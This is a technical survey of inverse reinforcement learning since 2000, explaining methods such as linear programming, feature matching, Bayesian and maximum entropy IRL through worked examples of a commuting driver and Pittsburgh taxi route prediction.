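# Inferring Goals and Preferences from Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning since 2000

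## What problem was posed in 2000, and what did it leave unsolved?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a helicopter pilot, a foraging bee or a piece of software. Given the agent's choices and some knowledge of the circumstances in which it made them, an observer looks for a reward function, a numerical scoring of states or actions, under which those choices make sense. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms under this name in 2000. Economists, psychologists and control engineers have studied closely related problems under other names, some since before 2000.

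Inverse reinforcement learning attracts interest largely because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want, yet they act on it all day. If an observer could reliably infer what people want from their actions, a machine could learn what to aim for by watching them. How far that is possible depends on what behaviour reveals, and even a very small example shows some of the limits.

### A driver at a junction

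Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For example, a driver on the way to the office reaches a junction and can turn onto the highway or into the back streets. These two turnings are the actions. There are five states: at the junction, on a clear highway, on a jammed highway, on the back streets, and at the office. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. In this example, the highway is clear on 80% of mornings and jammed on the other 20%, the back streets never vary, and every road ends at the office, where the driver stays. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

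The reward function assigns a number to each state. Suppose this driver cares only about travel time, so that the clear highway scores −10, the jam −40, the back streets −20 and everything else 0. The discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards; at γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and "always take the highway" is one example. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted total reward from there onwards. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. At the junction, Q for the highway is 0.9 × (0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −40) = −14.4, and Q for the back streets is 0.9 × −20 = −18. The highway has the higher Q, so a driver who cares only about travel time should take it every morning, even though it is sometimes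 jammed.

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches, typically by trial and error, for the policy with the highest value. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer knows an agent's policy and how its environment works, and must infer the reward function.

A simpler approach is to copy the observed behaviour. Behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, fits a rule from states to actions and leaves out reward. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this doesn't require assuming that the observed actions are optimal, and it may be enough for a machine that will work in the same conditions as the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour the observer sees). But a copied policy can fail when conditions change. Suppose roadworks raise the chance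 of a jam to 50%. A machine that copies the driver's policy still turns onto the highway, whereas one with the driver's reward function recalculates, finds an expected 25 minutes on the highway against 20 on the back streets, and changes route. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, argue more generally that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. Using a reward function in a new environment is called transfer.

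### The condition and the linear programme

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had two uses in mind. The first was in science, where a biologist cannot observe an animal's reward function directly and has to infer it. Their examples, according to a McGill University (2024) lecture, included foraging bees and singing birds. The second was in engineering, where writing a reward function by hand is awkward even for ordinary tasks. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a freeway, with a reward of +1 for closing the speed gap to the car ahead and −1 for widening it. This reward leaves out the car's distance from those in front and behind, and each new term means more tuning. Demonstrations might replace that tuning. Ng and Russell call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line Jordan Alexander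 quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

Control engineers had asked a version of the question long before. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, looked for every scoring rule under which a given control law is best, and solved the problem for a class of simple linear systems. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the question for learning agents, and his paper with Ng followed in 2000.

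Its central result is a test for whether a reward function explains a policy. Assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the entire policy, and that rewards depend only on the state. Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice is action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the matrix under some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no departure from it leads somewhere better on average, that is, when P₁V is at least as large as PₐV in every state. (The reward in the present state is the same whichever action follows, so it drops out of the comparison.) Substituting for V gives the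 condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

This is both necessary and sufficient, as Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress: every reward function that passes makes the observed policy optimal, and none that fails does. For the driver it boils down to a single inequality:

0.8 × R(clear highway) + 0.2 × R(jam) ≥ R(back streets).

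The true rewards satisfy the inequality, at −16 against −20, but so do many others. The driver might enjoy jams, or might hate back streets and not care about time. The reward for reaching the office does not appear in the inequality, because every route ends there, so the driver may either love or hate the job.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, in any MDP and for any policy. If R is zero then V is zero, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero whatever the transition probabilities are. A constant reward also satisfies it, because every state then has the same value and no action can lead to a better one. So nothing the driver does can rule out the hypothesis that the driver is indifferent to everything. Requiring the observed action to be strictly better than the alternatives excludes these cases, but Komanduru and Honorio show that if any reward function makes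 a policy strictly best, infinitely many do, even when one ignores differences of scale.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and dealt with it by adding two preferences of their own about what a good explanation looks like. It should separate the observed action from its rivals by a wide margin, and it should be simple, with few states carrying any reward. In symbols, their method looks for the R that maximises

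Σ over states of (the smallest advantage of action 1 over any alternative) − λ × Σ over states of |R(s)|,

subject to the condition above and to a cap on the size of any single reward, without which the margin could grow forever. The number λ sets how much simplicity counts. The problem can be written as a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly.

The commute can be solved by hand with the cap at 1 and λ at 0.5. The two turnings differ only at the junction, where the advantage of the highway is 0.8 × R(clear highway) + 0.2 × R(jam) − R(back streets). A point of reward on the clear highway adds 0.8 to this margin and 0.5 to the simplicity penalty, so that reward goes to +1. A point on the jam adds only 0.2 to the margin for the same penalty, so the jam stays at 0. Taking a point off the back streets adds 1 to the margin, so they go to −1. With λ at 0.9,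 only the −1 on the back streets remains, and with λ above 1, the answer is the zero function again.

The answer for λ = 0.5 predicts the driver's behaviour perfectly but misdescribes the driver, because it ranks a jam above the back streets when the real driver would give up 20 minutes to avoid one. On ordinary mornings the mistake has no effect. Once the roadworks begin, this reward function scores the highway at 0.5 and the back streets at −1, so a machine that relied on it would drive into the jams the driver had started to avoid. The argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore holds only if the observer has found a reward function close enough to the right one, and a wide margin and a short list of rewards are not evidence of that. Ng and Russell offered them as heuristics and acknowledged that others might work as well. One later alternative is maximum entropy, a rule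 for assuming as little as possible beyond the data.

### What the first algorithms took for granted

A heuristic cannot add information that the behaviour does not contain. Some changes to a reward function, such as potential-based shaping, leave the best policy in a given environment unchanged, so observing an optimal agent there cannot reveal them. The extent of this ambiguity became a separate research topic.

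The 2000 condition also assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. Suppose the driver takes the highway on most mornings and the back streets now and then, in the same circumstances. For both choices to be optimal, the two routes must have exactly the same value, which turns the inequality into an equation. If the back-street trips are absent-minded mistakes, the true reward function fails that equation, so even a few of them are enough to rule it out. Alexander notes that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

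The usual repair is softmax choice, the assumption that the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b.

The number β sets how strongly the agent favours options with higher value. For the driver, the two routes differ in value by 3.6. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the highway are exp(1.8), or about 6 to 1, so the driver takes it on roughly 86% of mornings. At β = 0 the driver is equally likely to take either route, and at β = 2 the driver takes the highway 99.9% of the time. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit, and AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality.

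Softmax choice allows for mistakes, and it also lets the observer infer how much better one route is from the proportion of mornings the driver takes each. Under perfect optimality, the observer learns only which route is better. But softmax makes a stronger claim about people. It makes errors common when the routes differ little in value and rare when they differ a lot, and a driver who takes the highway out of habit, or from a false belief about the traffic, does not err in that pattern. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, nobody can infer a reward function from a policy without assuming something about how the two are related. This assumption is the behavioural model, and in 2000 it was perfect optimality.

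The basic setting assumes that the observer knows the true transition probabilities and, implicitly, that the driver does too. If the observer wrongly believed that jams came on half of all mornings, the driver's real reward function would fail the test, with the highway scoring −25 against −20 for the alternative. The observer would then have to infer that the driver likes highways. Estimating the probabilities from data can reduce such errors, but in 2019 Komanduru and Honorio found no earlier method with a formal guarantee that a reward function fitted to estimated probabilities would also explain the policy under the true ones. They supplied one for a modified version of the linear programme. The number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and actions, but with the inverse square of the margin by which the observed policy beats its rivals, so small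 margins require many more samples. The guarantee covers errors in the observer's estimates, but not the driver's own mistaken beliefs about traffic.

Real problems have many more than five states, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* includes two extensions meant for them. The first replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state such as a car's average speed, so the observer has to find only the weights. The second works from a finite set of observed paths instead of a complete policy. It starts with a random policy, then repeatedly chooses the weights that make the demonstrator's paths look as good as possible compared with the policies collected so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. Each pass therefore requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The number of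 states also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so six variables with 100 levels each give a trillion states. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) judged the 2000 procedure not very practical or efficient, though an important first step.

The last assumption is that there is one demonstrator, with one reward function, who takes no notice of the observer. It is easy to miss because the driver example shares it. If the data mixed the trips of a commuter who hates jams with those of a commuter who hates back streets, the method would treat them as one person's trips. The observer also cannot ask the driver anything, and the driver cannot volunteer information. A driver who wanted to be understood could wait for a morning when the radio reported a jam and then take the back streets, which would settle in one trip a question that years of ordinary commuting leave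 open.

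## How can one reward function be chosen when many fit the behaviour?

The linear programme of 2000 favoured reward functions that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and gave nonzero reward to few states. These criteria led to a poor choice in the example of the commuter at the junction. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers proposed four other methods: feature matching, maximum margin planning, Bayesian inference and maximum entropy.

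A small data set helps to compare them. Suppose a driver often faces two choices. Pair 1 offers 10 miles of highway or 6 miles of local road, and the driver takes the highway 80% of the time. Pair 2 offers 4 highway miles plus 2 local miles, or 4 local miles, and the driver takes each option half the time. Assume that each highway mile lowers the driver's reward by h, each local mile lowers it by l, and nothing else matters. If the driver always chose optimally, both options in each pair would have to give the same reward, since the driver sometimes takes each. Then 10h = 6l and 4h + 2l = 4l, and the only solution is the degenerate one, h = l = 0.

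### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward function and looked for behaviour that would earn just as much of it. As in the 2000 version for large problems, reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with the features of state s in φ(s) and their weights in w. The weights are the same in every state, so they come outside the sum when one adds up a policy's rewards:

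E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The list μ(π) contains the policy's expected feature counts, discounted in the same way as rewards. Two policies with equal feature counts receive equal reward under every possible w, including the demonstrator's unknown w. If the feature counts lie within a distance ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the two rewards differ by at most ε. In Pair 1 the driver averages 8 highway miles and 1.2 local miles, so a machine with the same averages receives the same reward as the driver, whatever h and l are.

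The procedure refines the 2000 method for observed paths. Like that method, it builds up a collection of policies by alternating between choosing reward weights and computing the best policy for them. It now limits the weight vector to a length of at most 1, and chooses the weights that maximise the demonstrator's margin over the best policy in the collection. It stops once that margin is ε or less.

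At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's. The machine can draw one policy at random at the start of each trip, or a person can inspect the collection and pick one. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of passes is at most of the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)), where k is the number of features. This bound does not depend on the number of states.

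They tested the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them dangerous. The learned policies visibly copied every style. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding with other cars 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. The weights mostly made sense as well, with collisions weighted negatively for the careful driver and positively for the reckless one. But the theory gives no guarantee about the weights, and they were sometimes misleading. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, but the method gave collisions a small positive weight, which implies a slight preference for hitting them.

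Another weakness of feature matching is that very different behaviour can produce the same feature counts. Suppose three routes have 2, 4 and 6 left turns, and a driver averages 4. The driver may always take the middle route or may alternate between the other two. If left turns are the only feature, a learner that does either will match the driver. This is harmless if the driver cares only about left turns. If the features leave out something else the driver cares about, the learner can fall short of the driver by as much as the reward from what was left out. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that an imperfect demonstrator generally forces the learner to mix policies, that many mixtures fit equally well, and that Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose among them.

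### Maximum margin planning

A guarantee about matching behaviour in one environment is of limited use to a robot that has to cross new terrain. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted costs that a route planner could apply to maps it had never seen, in place of the costs that engineers were tuning by hand. Their training examples are maps, each with a path that a person has drawn on it. The method looks for weights under which the person's path beats every alternative by a margin, and the margin grows with how different the alternative is:

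w·f(person's path) + ζ ≥ w·f(other path) + L(other path), for every other path.

Here f gives the feature counts along a path. The loss L might count the map squares that the other path crosses and the person's path does not, so the person's path must score only slightly better than a near copy but much better than a long detour. The slack ζ lets an example violate its condition, but with a penalty. Among the weights and slacks that satisfy these conditions, the method picks those that minimise ½|w|² plus a constant times the total slack. It penalises |w|² because doubling every weight would double every margin without changing any route.

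A map has far too many paths to check one by one, but the algorithm only needs to check the strongest competitor to the person's path. On each pass, it temporarily makes the squares off the person's path more attractive, uses any fast, ordinary planner to find the best path on the altered map, and compares that path's feature counts with those of the person's path. It then moves the weights towards the features of the person's path and away from those of the competitor, shrinks all the weights slightly, and repeats.

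Ratliff and colleagues trained a route planner on one example path along a road in a satellite image, and the learned costs kept it on roads in a different region. When the example path ran through woodland instead, the planner chose routes hidden among the trees. On laser-scanned terrain, they also tried a simple classifier that copies behaviour by predicting the next move. It got 70% to 85% of individual moves right but still produced poor paths, because a route depends on many moves fitting together.

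The method suits a consistent demonstrator, but the driver with the two pairs is inconsistent. Suppose that the loss is 1 for taking the other route, that slack is penalised in proportion to its size, that the penalty on large weights is light, and that no mile may have a negative cost. The method then assigns a cost of 0 to each highway mile and 1/6 to each local mile, which makes the highway in Pair 1 better by exactly 1. Slack accounts for the trips on which the driver chose differently. The result would be the same if the driver had taken the highway on 60% of trips or on 99% of them, so the method discards the information in the proportions. It also implies that the driver would go 100 miles by highway to avoid one local mile. This would not have troubled Ratliff and colleagues much, since they set out to reproduce routes and took no position on whether a real reward function lay behind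 them. But it is a serious fault for an observer who wants to know what the driver cares about.

### A distribution over reward functions

Both methods return a single reward function without showing how many others would fit the behaviour equally well. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one reward function, and that the observer should keep every candidate and assign each a probability.

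The calculation starts from a prior, P(R), which states how plausible each reward function is before any observation. The likelihood, P(a | s, R), is the softmax formula from the junction, with α in place of β and Q\*(s, a) in place of Q(s, a). Q\*(s, a) is the value, under R, of taking action a and behaving optimally from then on. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of R is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every observed action:

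P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

This example uses α = 1 and three candidates for the driver's costs, all equally plausible at the start. The driver takes the highway in four of the first five encounters with Pair 1, and in 40 of the first 50.

| Cost per highway mile | Cost per local mile | Predicted highway share | Probability after 5 trips | Probability after 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
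| 0.69 | 1.39 | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.23 | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.69 | 1.16 | 50% | 16% | under 0.01% |

More data rules out the candidate that predicts the wrong share, but it never distinguishes the other two, because they predict the same behaviour in Pair 1 even though they describe very different drivers. This tie is visible in the posterior, whereas another method would have hidden it.

When several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, the prior determines which is most probable. A uniform prior makes all rewards within some range equally probable. A Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, expresses the belief that most states have almost no reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes suits problems with a few goal states. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most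 probable reward function under a Laplace prior. Ng and Russell's preference for rewards in only a few states was therefore a prior belief about the world, although they had not presented it as one.

With realistic numbers of states nobody can tabulate the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders over a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
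2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal there, and if it isn't, repair it with a few steps of planning.
4. Move to the neighbour with probability 1 if its posterior is higher, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors. Return to step 2.

In the long run the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The calculation uses only ratios of probabilities, so it doesn't need the constant that would make them add up to 1. To act, a machine can average the sampled reward functions and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this policy has the smallest expected loss. They tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using imperfect computer programs as demonstrators. It came closer than the 2000 algorithm both to the true rewards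 and to the best achievable performance.

The main weakness of Bayesian IRL is how much computation it needs. Finding Q\* requires planning, so each new candidate reward function may require solving another planning problem, and a useful sample takes thousands of candidates. As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments.

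Part of the remedy was to turn the calculation round. Getting from rewards to optimal values takes planning, but getting from optimal values back to rewards takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max Q\*(s′, b)], with the maximum over the next actions b.

A later sampler, ValueWalk, therefore explores values of Q\* and computes the rewards from them. This avoids the repeated planning but still works poorly when there are many dimensions to explore. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) also works from Q\* to rewards, but replaces sampling with variational inference, which picks from a convenient family of distributions the one that best approximates the posterior. Its method, QVIRL, uses a neural network that takes in a state and an action and outputs a mean and a spread for Q\*, along with a code used to compute how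 strongly any two Q\* values move together. These correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action's value in a state changes no choice, so the data constrain the differences between values much more tightly than the values themselves. Training favours a network that makes the demonstrator's actions probable and keeps the implied distribution over rewards close to the prior. The maximum in the formula does not exactly follow a bell curve, so QVIRL approximates its distribution with one.

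QVIRL computes a joint distribution over optimal values and rewards, and unlike the earlier samplers, it can do so in problems as large as an Atari game seen as raw pixels. It is the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from pixels. From 20 demonstrations per game, it averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives a single estimate and no uncertainty. The uncertainty is useful because the learner can request demonstrations where its estimates are uncertain. In a simulated moon landing, choosing the demonstrations' starting points this way worked clearly better than choosing them at random.

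The uncertainty estimates are better tested on small problems than on large ones. On 100 small grid worlds, the ranges that should have contained the true reward 90% of the time did so 90.1% of the time for QVIRL, 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. Bajgar and colleagues could make this comparison because ValueWalk can sample the true posterior of an eight-by-eight grid. It can't do so for Atari, so there is no such check on the larger problems. Even on the grids, QVIRL was weaker at the extremes, and its policies scored 49.7 against ValueWalk's 62.1 when the aim was to do well in the worst 10% of cases. The demonstrators in both the grid worlds and the Atari games were programs that actually chose by softmax, so the tests are little guide to how the methods would work on people who choose in some other way.

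### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues added a rule to feature matching for choosing among the many behaviours that match. The driver who averages 4 left turns over routes with 2, 4 and 6 might always take the middle route or never take it, but the average is no evidence for either preference. Giving each route a probability of one third also matches the average, without assuming such a preference. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most even distribution that fits the facts. Gleave and Toyer note that this choice also limits risk, because it keeps the expected prediction error, measured by log loss, as low as possible if an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit.

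Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome. Write ζ for a path, f(ζ) for its feature counts and f̃ for the demonstrator's average counts. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) while keeping Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here a list θ for the features and a number ν for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

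−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + ν = 0, which gives P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. The resulting distribution is a softmax over whole paths, with the multipliers θ acting as reward weights. Its exponential form follows from the entropy rule and does not have to be assumed.

The weights still have to come from the data. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature counts. The gradient is therefore

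f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ), or observed minus expected feature counts.

If the driver covers more highway miles than the model predicts, the weight on highway miles goes up. The weights stop changing when the model's predicted counts match the driver's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward still holds.

The two pairs can now be solved by hand. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the difference in their costs. In Pair 1 the odds are 80 to 20, so

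6l − 10h = ln 4 = 1.386.

In Pair 2 the odds are even, so 4l = 4h + 2l, or l = 2h. Substituting gives 12h − 10h = 1.386, so h = 0.693 and l = 1.386. For this driver, one local mile has the same cost as two highway miles. (The values assume β = 1 in the softmax formula.) Following the gradient leads to the same solution. With both costs at zero, the model's expected counts in Pair 1 are 5 highway and 3 local miles, while the driver averages 8 and 1.2, so the first correction raises the highway weight and lowers the local one. At the solution, the expected counts match the driver's averages.

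In a new choice between 5 highway miles and 3 local miles, the costs are 3.466 and 4.159. The difference of 0.693 gives odds of exp(0.693) = 2 to 1 in favour of the highway, so the driver should take it with probability 2/3.

Pair 1 alone is enough to make that prediction, because the new choice is Pair 1 at half the size. Any costs that fit Pair 1 would give 2/3, including 0 per highway mile and 0.23 per local mile. Pair 2 affects the prediction when the new choice isn't a scaled version of Pair 1. For a choice between 5 highway miles and 5 local miles, the costs solved from both pairs give the highway a probability of 97%, while the free-highway costs give it 76%. With Pair 1 alone, maximum entropy would select one distribution over routes but leave a whole line of possible costs. *A Survey of Maximum Entropy-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the 2008 method with having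 systematically resolved the ambiguity of rewards, but the method resolved the ambiguity about behaviour, and resolved the ambiguity about rewards only as far as the data allow.

On a real road network nobody can list the paths, because their number grows exponentially with length. But the sum over paths splits up by first action, then by second action, and so on. If V(s) is the logarithm of the summed exp(reward) over all paths starting from s, splitting the sum gives a recursion known as the soft Bellman equation, here with discounting and random outcomes included:

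Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the available actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest Q, while this one takes a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In Pair 1 the better route is worth −6.93 and V is slightly higher, at −6.71, because in this model having an alternative adds value. Economists had separately derived closely related equations, as Rawat and Rust describe.

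Learning then consists of repeating three steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Set V to zero at the destination, work back from there to compute Q and V everywhere under the current weights, and turn them into a policy.
2. **Forward pass.** Start from where the trips begin and follow the policy and the transition probabilities forward, adding up how often each state comes up. Multiplying these frequencies by the features gives the expected counts.
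3. **Update.** Add to θ a small step times the observed counts minus the expected counts.

This policy also differs from the one in Bayesian IRL, which applies softmax to Q\* at each junction separately. For example, three equally good routes might lead from A to B, with one branching off at the first junction and the other two sharing a road before separating. Softmax on Q\* gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each, and the shares differ on the way back from B to A. Maximum entropy gives each route a third in both directions, because V is higher at the start of a road that leads to two good routes. Ziebart and colleagues considered the uneven split a defect, and their model predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers better than the junction-by-junction version. But if the two routes that share a road differ by only a block, most drivers would think of them as one route, and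 50-25-25 would be closer to the truth.

### Why random outcomes need causal entropy

The path formula was derived for worlds where each action has only one possible outcome. For worlds where outcomes are random, the 2008 paper gave an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it. This approximation assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

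The commuter at the junction shows how the formula goes wrong when that is false. During the roadworks the highway is clear half the time, at −10, and jammed half the time, at −40, while the back streets always score −20. With β = 1 and no discounting, the highway's weight is 0.5 × exp(−10) + 0.5 × exp(−40), the back streets' weight is exp(−20), and the formula favours the highway by about 11,000 to 1. The highway's true average is −25, so a sensible driver avoids it. The formula favours it because it treats a clear road as something the driver can choose, at a small penalty of log 2. Gleave and Toyer give a starker case, in which the same formula can favour a coin toss between +1 and −100 over a slightly longer path that reaches the +1 for certain.

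The error is reversed in inference. Suppose the commuter takes the back streets at odds of 148 to 1, as softmax choice on the true averages implies. An observer using this formula would have to conclude that even a clear highway costs this driver about 24, when it costs 10.

The fault lies in which entropy the method maximises. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of two parts, the randomness of the driver's choices and the randomness of the traffic. Maximising the total gives credit for actions with unpredictable results. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced it with a measure suited to information that arrives step by step. Causal entropy is

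E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

which counts only the randomness in the choices, each given what the driver knows at that moment. It removes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the "bonus entropy" of the environment. Maximising causal entropy subject to matching feature counts leads to the soft Bellman equation as written above. The difference from the 2008 approximation comes down to one term. There, the value of what follows an action is log E[exp V(s′)], which the best outcome dominates. In the causal version it is E[V(s′)], an ordinary average over things the driver doesn't control. For the highway under roadworks the first gives −10.7 and the second −25, and the causal model sends the driver into the back streets at 148 to 1. When every action has a certain outcome the two versions are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement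 Learning* (2019) notes, so the simpler one is safe for a road map with fixed costs.

Maximum causal entropy became the most popular form of IRL. The classical algorithms need rewards that are linear in the features, a modest number of discrete states, and known transition probabilities. Neural-network versions relax these limits, but the argument from matching feature counts no longer applies when the reward is nonlinear. Gleave and Toyer point out that one can still interpret the method as choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable, and that it appears to work well in practice.

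*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still justifies the principle as giving "the least biased explanation of the data". That is true relative to the features the observer has chosen to count. If every highway in the records carried a toll that the observer had left out, the fitted 0.693 per mile would include the toll, and the model would still predict that the driver avoids highways after the tolls were removed. The exponential form of the errors comes from the observer's ignorance about the driver, not from evidence about how drivers err.

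## What can be learned from the routes drivers choose?

Driving suits inverse reinforcement learning unusually well. A road map supplies the states and actions, a turn almost always leads where the driver expects, and satellite positioning (GPS) records thousands of choices without anyone having to question drivers. Drivers also care about more than speed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of the routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students which way they would go on four familiar trips in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snow. On the trip the students knew best, none of the seven routes got more than 8 votes in any situation, and 15 of the 21 students changed route depending on the situation.

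### Learning road costs from taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues presented their model, PROCAB ("Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior"), at a conference on ubiquitous computing, the study of computers built into everyday surroundings. They wanted a navigation device that could warn drivers of a hazard ahead even if they had not entered a destination.

PROCAB is the maximum entropy model with costs in place of rewards. The cost of a road segment is a weighted sum of features such as road type, speed category, number of lanes and the turn needed to enter it. Additional context features include copies of the road features that apply only at certain times of the day or week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures, collected every 15 minutes. The model can therefore learn a higher cost for interstate miles in the evening rush hour than at night, and apply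 it to an interstate that no driver in the data has used. Ziebart and colleagues also gave each segment its own feature to cover anything they could not observe, so PROCAB can still learn some habits specific to particular roads, although a penalty on large weights limits this.

The usual alternative was a Markov model, which predicts turns by counting what drivers did at each junction, perhaps separately for each destination. On a large map, most combinations of junction and destination never appear in the data. Ziebart and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the map into finer and finer destination cells. Although this told the Markov model more precisely where the driver was going, its accuracy at predicting turns fell from 85.8% with one cell to 59.3% with four million. PROCAB avoids the problem because it uses the same road costs for every destination. If a road becomes congested,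 its cost rises and every route that uses it becomes less probable, including routes to destinations for which the data contain no example of that jam.

The data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Over three months they drove more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers used 80% of the routes to learn one set of weights for all 25 drivers and the other 20% for testing. The results therefore describe what the drivers had in common and leave out the personal differences found in the student survey.

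When the destination was known, PROCAB correctly predicted 93.2% of turns at junctions where drivers had a real choice. Its accuracy fell to 91.0% without time of day and traffic reports, and the best Markov model reached 86.2%. Predicting a whole route is harder. On average, PROCAB's predicted route matched 82.6% of the real route's distance, compared with 72.5% for a planner that always chose the fastest route. PROCAB matched at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of routes, and the fastest-route planner did so on 44.0%.

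Part of this lead may come from better information about delays. The fastest-route planner estimated times from each road's length and speed category, while PROCAB also had the traffic reports. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reviews a comparison without context such as traffic reports. Maximum entropy matched 53.0% of routes and the fastest-route planner 43.1%, so learned costs still helped. Softmax choice at each junction matched 50.8%, and maximum margin planning 46.6%.

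### Guessing the destination

The same costs can help to infer where a driver is going. A route that would be a strange way to reach the airport is evidence that the driver isn't going there. Psychologists use similar reasoning to model how people infer each other's goals. For a driver who has gone from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination),

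where Z adds up exp(−cost) over all routes between two points. The cost of the route so far is the same whatever the destination, so it drops out. P(destination) is the prior, which PROCAB takes from where earlier trips with a similar starting point ended.

Suppose the office and the airport are equally likely destinations at the start. Taking −log Z as the overall cost of a trip, the cost from home is 6 to the office and 8 to the airport. A few miles later, it is 5 to the office and 4 to the airport. The cost has fallen by 1 for the office and by 4 for the airport, so the odds favour the airport by exp(4 − 1), or about 20 to 1.

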